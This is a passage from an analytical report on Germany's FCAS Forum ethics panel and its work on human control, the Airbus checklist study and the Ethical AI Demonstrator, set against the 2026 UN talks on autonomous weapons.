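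The Review Conference opened on 16 November. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was then weakened. By Thursday evening the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the delegates considered a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. During the night the majority gave up the promise of a binding protocol, and at about two o'clock it offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

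The parties accepted that version shortly before five on Saturday morning. They now have until 2028 to "elaborate" an accord that may or may not be legally binding, and any of them can still block it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But she acknowledged that it might fall short. Løvold concluded that states serious about the issue would have to pursue it elsewhere.

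Germany accepted the result, as every party had to for the text to pass. Løvold blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text and did not mention Germany. Germany's position has not yet been seriously tested, since supporting a mandate was easy for a government whose own definition of LAWS covers hardly anything it plans to buy. If like-minded states now negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, Germany will have to say how wide a ban it would accept while Russia accepts none.

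The issue is also being debated in Berlin again. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, published during the conference, Marxsen (2026) urged Germany to press hard for international rules and wrote that "relevant human control" still needed defining. In December Ralf Stegner, a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag, demanded clearer rules for the Bundeswehr's own use of autonomous weapons with regard to the ministry's AI policy, according to *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* (2026).

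### What the diplomats told the Forum

The foreign ministry took part in the Forum from the first meeting. Isabel Sarasin, who worked on conventional arms control at the ministry, was a member. In her entry on the Forum's website, she wrote that the ministry wanted global standards for autonomous functions in weapons, and that developing those standards required exchange with "all relevant actors". The members heard about the CCW talks at least twice, in 2019 and in October 2021.

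The second briefing, whose speaker the minutes do not name, covered the guiding principles, the French ethics committee's opinion and the Franco-German paper, which the organisers attached to the minutes. The speaker saw "a lot of convergence" around two tiers, between states that wanted no further rules and an ambitious group that wanted a legally binding ban. The consensus rule made this "obviously not easy for the chair". Participants heard that technologies nobody has developed yet are harder to regulate, a difficulty that also applied to FCAS.

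Participants in the discussion were encouraged that states agreed a human must be part of the chain that decides on lethal force. They also noted that operators cannot fully oversee all the AI processes during a mission, and that "direct human-machine interaction" is "not required in every action". How to divide responsibility between manufacturer and operator remained open.

That remark about interaction closely resembles what the defence ministry wrote in its AI policy more than four years later. The policy may have drawn on the Forum, but officials from both ministries sat on the panel and could have brought the idea with them. The two-tier approach did not originate in the October meeting, because France's ethics committee and the two governments had set it out months earlier. At this briefing, the traceable information went from the diplomats to the Forum.

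The October minutes contain no evidence that the Forum influenced Germany's position in Geneva. They mention no German paper there that drew on the Forum's work, and no request from members that the foreign ministry took up. Among the next steps, participants asked for common definitions of "ethics" and "ethical judgements" and for more work on telling civilian from military targets, but not for a definition of LAWS. The officials may still have taken arguments back to their ministries, but the minutes do not show that they did.

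### The January 2022 article and the definition of LAWS

Marischka was referring to the article on a "European way" by Bossong, Rieks and Koch, which the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung printed in January 2022. The FCAS Forum's *Articles & Interviews* describes it as a piece on responsible AI, FCAS and "ethics-by-design", which means giving engineers ethical requirements alongside technical ones. According to Marischka, the three tried to discredit the term "autonomous weapons systems" as "deliberately misleading" and a "politically charged" catchphrase.

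He quoted only these fragments, without the surrounding sentences, so the complaint can be read in two ways. It may have been that people apply the term to systems such as FCAS, which its planners intend to keep under human command. That would be an argument about one project. It may also have been an objection to the term altogether, which would be an attack on the subject of the Geneva talks. Koch's other writing is consistent with either reading. In his December 2021 essay he had also called "human-in-the-loop" wording misleading, yet in 2019 he had himself used the phrase "technical autonomy" for software that automates the steps leading to a weapon's use and controls sensors, platforms and weapons.

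Marischka attributed the article to leading figures of the Forum. That description fits Koch, but Bossong was an ordinary member and Rieks has no entry among the Forum's experts. Marischka also called the article an early statement, although five of the Forum's seven meetings had already taken place. The article was a newspaper piece by three people, not a position of the panel, although the organisers listed it on the website.

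He accused the Forum of working towards a very wide definition of responsible human control and a narrow definition of LAWS. The minutes of October 2021 and Koch's essay support the first claim. For the second, he cited only the newspaper article. Germany did adopt a narrow definition, which appears in the Franco-German paper, which is older than the article, and in the ministry's footnote, which appeared three years after the Forum's last listed meeting.

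The Forum's membership does not settle the matter either. Anja Dahlmann studied the CCW negotiations and named human control as her particular interest when she joined. Given her warnings in the drone debate, she seems unlikely to have joined a campaign to define the problem away. Frank Sauer's membership gives the Forum's defenders less support. He too researches arms control, and he wrote on joining that he wanted to use technology fully while "maintaining human control and responsibility". But in July 2026 he and his university colleague Vanessa Vohs welcomed the ministry's AI policy under the headline "Bye bye, human in the loop".

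According to Fersen, Marischka replied that wording like the ministry's is extremely rare in the literature and in German comes almost entirely from one of those two authors, presumably Sauer. If Marischka is right, a member of the Forum may have influenced German policy on autonomous weapons, but through Sauer's own publications, which he would probably have written without the Forum. It would also mean that an arms-control researcher reached the ministry's view of control independently, which counts against the idea that only industry wanted it.

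Marischka himself wrote only that the Forum had "presumably" done international efforts at regulation a disservice, and he credited it with seriously wanting to keep people in decisions about lethal force. Russia and the United States stopped negotiations in 2026, while Germany had asked for a mandate despite its narrow definition of autonomous weapons. The definition may even have made it easier for Germany to ask, since a ban based on it would not have affected FCAS.

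## What the Forum produced, and the charge of ethics-washing

The Forum's members decided at their first meeting to concentrate on engineering. Its two most substantial products, a paper by Airbus engineers and a simulation called the Ethical AI Demonstrator, concern the design of FCAS. The rest consists of minutes, slides, articles, interviews and a Konrad Adenauer Foundation book on AI and the Bundeswehr to which many participants contributed. If the Forum influenced FCAS, it did so through this work or through unpublished conversations.

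### A checklist and a standard

In April 2021 Airbus presented the engineers' paper to the Forum. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS* (Azzano, Boria et al., 2021) examines how the ethics and law of military AI would affect the system's technical design. It uses ALTAI, a checklist of 131 questions under seven headings that a group of 52 experts drew up for the European Commission. One of the questions shown in the paper is whether independent third parties can audit the system.

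The engineers picked out eight uses of AI in FCAS. They considered three fairly uncritical: operator training, cyber security and cutting life-cycle costs. The other five included mission planning, swarm guidance, and threat assessment and weapon aiming. They tried the ALTAI checklist on only one use, detecting and identifying targets, and tried only its sections on transparency and accountability. About 90 percent of the questions in those sections applied completely, which the engineers summarized as "full applicability of ALTAI". They left for later the sections on human oversight and on technical robustness and safety, arguably the most important ones for a weapon. They also wrote comments and recommendations on each question they tried, but the shortened version on the Forum's website leaves these out, so outsiders can't see how Airbus answered the questions.

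According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, one participant objected that the list was general enough to apply equally to Facebook or self-driving cars, and that nobody could derive an "ethics by design" from it. The participant wanted the Forum to study particular uses closely with pilots, then give the engineers clear ethical requirements in a kind of "ethics roadmap". The objection was fair, because an engineer who is asked whether users understand the system's decisions can infer that the system should explain them, but not how good the explanation must be before someone fires a missile. The later minutes do not mention an ethics roadmap.

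Airbus had also looked at IEEE 7000, a standard the engineering association IEEE published in 2021. It gives engineers a traceable process for turning stakeholders' values into system requirements, as *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) explains. This was closer to what the participant wanted. Sarah Spiekermann, the Vienna professor who had spoken to the Forum in 2020, held a workshop on the standard in February 2021 and a three-day training course in March 2023.

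The members were not sure that IEEE 7000 suited a weapon system. The FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) notes that the standard "may not be fully applicable" to FCAS, and that the members might help to shape a related standard that was. In March 2023 Koch again presented reasons for doubt, but the minutes mention only that IEEE 7000 was originally for non-military uses. One likely difficulty is that the method starts from the values of the people a product affects, and some of the people a weapon affects are its targets. Neither meeting's minutes record a decision to adopt the standard.

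### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

Airbus, Fraunhofer FKIE and the company Data Machine Intelligence developed the demonstrator. They presented version 1.0 to the Forum in October 2022 and version 2.0 in March 2023. When FKIE announced the project in August 2021, it said the goal was to lay the foundations for the certification and "ethical approval" of FCAS.

The user plays the operator of a remote carrier's sensors in a search for enemy air defences, the scenario Koch described in his 2021 essay. The target is the SA-22 Greyhound, a Russian system with 12 missiles, cannons and a radar on a four-axle truck. Software searches simulated video for such vehicles and labels each one it finds with a type and a probability, for example SA-22 at 83 percent. The user can enlarge the picture and see which parts the software has recognised, such as the radar. The display also shows whether intercepted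 signals support the identification and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force. The user then confirms the target, rejects it or asks for a review.

So the software searches and a person decides. How much control the person has depends on what they can find out in the time available, and participants saw several problems.

The software can mistake other vehicles for launchers. Koch and Grohs warned on their slides that many civilian trucks look similar, as do many of the Bundeswehr's own. They also noted that some SA-22s, such as those of the United Arab Emirates, are mounted on German-made trucks. In April 2021 a participant pointed out that an enemy could distort the image by pulling a coloured tarpaulin over the launcher. The builders planned to combine the pictures with signals intelligence, which would help only if the launcher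 was transmitting.

Time was another problem. The first sketch, in April 2021, gave the user 30 seconds to decide. One participant called this very unrealistic because decisions in an aircraft usually have to be made in three to five seconds. Others replied that good design could give operators more time by collecting and processing data earlier and leaving them less flying to do. The minutes record no minimum time for each decision, which would have been a concrete ethical requirement. In the October 2021 version, the user had to assess as many detected objects as possible in a limited time, according to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021).

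The percentage caused the most discussion. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes of October 2021, participants wanted to know whether a given figure meant "engage or not engage". Someone warned that 80 percent seems high to some people and low to others. The legal answer was that rules of engagement "will never set you a clear percentage", and that the person acting has to be sure and is legally responsible. The reply from the operator's side was that soldiers always act on probabilities, with or without AI, and can never be sure in fog or under stress. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and together they leave the operator responsible for a judgement without a standard for how sure to be.

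In *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, Koch (2022) noted that military reports already attach numbers to words, with "probable", for instance, meaning more than 90 percent. He considered a rule under which a system could classify someone as a combatant only above a certain probability, and could not attack automatically below it. But he recognised that such a threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks was acceptable. The rule would limit automatic attacks, whereas in the demonstrator a person confirms each target.

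After seeing the scenario in October 2021, participants still asked "what is precisely the ethical challenge?" A year later they wanted politicians and ethicists to define what an AI may decide at all. The minutes of March 2023 repeat this request almost word for word, so the Forum had still not settled what an AI may decide, and most of the engineers' other requirements would depend on that.

### Ueberschär's warning

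Ethics-washing means using ethical talk or advisory bodies to gain legitimacy without changing what one builds or does. In the Forum's case, the word came from Ueberschär, who warned of an "ethics-washing machine" ("Ethikwaschmaschine"). The panel had barely begun its work at the time, so she was not judging its record.

The danger came from secrecy. She argued that to give qualified advice, the panel would need to know how the designers thought about programming the system, from rules of engagement to what it should be able to do. She accepted that the state has good reasons to keep such information from the panel. But without it, the members would have to stay vague, would have little or no influence and could end up lending the project an ethical appearance. Access to the information would let them advise properly, but they could not discuss secrets with the public, and the panel was also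 supposed to be a bridge to the public.

She saw another dilemma in the panel's democratic legitimacy. The people running FCAS answer to the government and parliament, while the panel was outside the political process, which left it free to choose its topics and judge independently. But if it did influence FCAS, an unelected group without a mandate would be helping to steer a project that democratic institutions must steer. Having influence could therefore be a problem for the Forum, as well as having none.

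Ueberschär thought the panel's best chance was to stimulate a critical public debate. She is on the attendance list of every meeting listed on the website, so she evidently thought the attempt worthwhile. Her attendance doesn't show whether she thought the danger had passed.

The published papers give no sign that the outside members received secret design information. In October 2021 they saw a mock-up with simulated video, built around target-recognition software that Airbus had already developed. The officials and Airbus managers on the panel presumably knew more, but Ueberschär was concerned with what the whole panel could use. The public learned little about the real software either. In August 2023, according to Marischka, a consortium including IBM and the start-up Helsing received the first contracts for an "AI backbone" for FCAS. The news site Netzpolitik reported that the responsible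 agency would not disclose the contents or cost of an AI contract for the project.

### The outside critics

Marischka accepted that the Forum was serious about guaranteeing human involvement through the system's design, and did not accuse it of ethics-washing. But he doubted that the Forum would prevail if this meant giving up tactical advantages, and asked why France and Spain would accept a design that could not compete in combat or on the market. No French officials attended the Forum's meetings, so it had little chance to find out. He also criticised the Forum for largely ignoring AI in electronic warfare.

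Marischka's best-known objection concerns the percentages. He wrote that rules of engagement could define the figure at which an attack should go ahead, that participants had mentioned 70 or 80 percent, and that this was apparently what the Forum meant by "responsible human control". The minutes only partly support him. A participant did suggest that the rules might settle what a percentage means, but the legal answer was that they never would, and it gave 70 and 80 percent only as examples of what the person has to weigh up. Koch's 2022 paper would have been better evidence for Marischka, because in it a threshold does help determine whether a system may attack.

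Marischka also found no sign that the system would estimate possible civilian casualties, or that such an estimate would influence the decision to attack. The October 2021 minutes cover civilians, but mainly how to distinguish them from military targets. Participants heard that the AI classified only vehicles and that making this distinction was harder. They asked whether an AI could detect whether a person was carrying a weapon or taking part in hostilities, and left the issue as a "task for the group". The later minutes do not report that the group completed it.

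Even if it had, Marischka's point would stand, because an operator who has correctly identified a launcher still has to judge whether the harm to civilians would be proportionate. Koch discussed proportionality, but mainly to say that nobody could yet translate it into an algorithm. That is a reason to leave the judgement to a person, but it does not justify leaving out a casualty estimate, which would help that person make it.

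Hälterlein and Weber (2024) examined the demonstrator more closely in *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*. They argued that users must either check every object, losing most of the speed that automation provides, or trust the software. Highlighting a radar does not explain how the software identified it. The screenshot they studied shows only two vehicles, but on a busy street the software would have to filter out unlikely targets, and someone would have to set the cut-off. A low cut-off produces more false alarms, while a high one misses more real launchers. A precise figure such as 83 percent may also make people trust the machine even more than they already tend to, because it looks objective.

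They cited research that attributes fatal decisions in the Iraq War partly to such excessive trust, known as automation bias. In that war, the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. This is awkward for the speakers who had compared FCAS with Patriot in March 2023. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, Patriot's automation had worked "without raising any significant questions".

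Hälterlein and Weber concluded that people cannot meaningfully control such a system unless they give up the gain in speed, and probably not even then. Their evidence does not fully support this. The air force had confirmed that recognising the launcher in the scenario was hopeless without AI, so the software could be useful even to someone who checks each target slowly. Koch planned an experiment in which users would search for vehicles with and without AI. It could have measured how often people follow a wrong recommendation, but the Forum's minutes contain no such results.

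The two researchers came closer than Marischka to a charge of ethics-washing, though they did not use the term either. They described talk of "responsible AI" by major powers, armed forces and the arms industry as an evasive manoeuvre in response to criticism, and used FCAS as their example.

### The defenders' reply

Rieks and Koch defended their approach, without naming these critics, in the interview *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act* (Ethics and Armed Forces, 2024). Rieks reversed the argument about speed, saying that people cannot keep up with modern combat unaided and need AI to stay in the loop. He said a country that banned it would fulfil its responsibility but "lose every conflict". He added that giving up control makes no military sense and that a person should always be able to override the machine.

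The appeal to military self-interest is convincing for weapons that nobody controls. It is less convincing for hasty approvals, because a commander in a hurry has less reason to want an operator who hesitates. Rieks saw that operators could be blamed both for trusting bad advice and for ignoring good advice from an expensive system. One of his remedies was for the AI to indicate how certain it is, which again raises the unsettled question of what a percentage means.

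Koch said the demonstrator shows soldiers what AI can do, can only just do and cannot do in a given situation. He also called it a "Requirement Definator" that would help the air force, researchers and industry work out what the system needs. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2023), by Oßwald, Bartolosch and colleagues, who developed the demonstrator, gives it a more modest purpose, to "facilitate and accelerate discussions". The paper does not mention the ethical approval that FKIE had announced two years earlier.

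### Did the Forum change FCAS?

The Forum's published record contains no example of the engineers changing a requirement, rejecting a function on ethical grounds or binding themselves to a standard because of the Forum. Any of these would count as real influence.

In October 2021, at the meeting where the builders presented the demonstrator's scenario, Forum members heard that the air chiefs of the three countries had already approved the first common operational requirements. The programme was at an early stage, so the Forum could still have influenced later requirements. But when asked in a 2024 interview about the group's tasks and methods, Koch described ongoing investigations and did not name a requirement that FCAS had adopted.

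The Forum was also not looking for functions to reject. The Airbus engineers had concluded that they could not sort uses of AI strictly into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In October 2021 participants said the discussion should not become a debate about whether to have AI at all. Rieks said in the interview that the aim was "not to restrict functionality" but to reduce abuse significantly. A panel can improve a weapon without rejecting anything, for example by giving the operator better information, but outsiders then find it harder to see whether the panel made a difference.

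The demonstrator shows the clearest traces of members' comments. In April 2021 a participant asked for a scenario in which conditions change, and the slides of March 2023 show a "dynamic scenario" with moving troops and launchers. In October 2021 someone asked why the software gave no reasons for its percentage. By 2023 it computed and displayed explanations, although the builders had planned this before the question was asked. Koch and Grohs also proposed embedding the demonstrator in the FCAS prototyping laboratory, where the air force could comment on it.

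Airbus used the Forum in its publicity. Its *Future Combat Air System FCAS enter the internet of military things* (2023), an article promoting the combat cloud, raised the question of how far the system would support decisions and then referred readers to the panel. The article appeared in November, eight months after the last meeting listed on the website, but described the panel in the present tense. This shows Airbus seeking legitimacy from the Forum, which is one part of ethics-washing. The other part, that nothing changed, is harder to establish because much of the design work is secret.

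The last entry in Koch and Grohs's timeline is a new technology roadmap due in July 2023, beside which they wrote "Umsetzung der AG-Einsichten?" ("implementation of the working group's insights?"). They presented the slide in March, before the roadmap was due, so the question mark does not necessarily indicate disappointment. The FCAS Forum's home page has no information on whether the insights were implemented.
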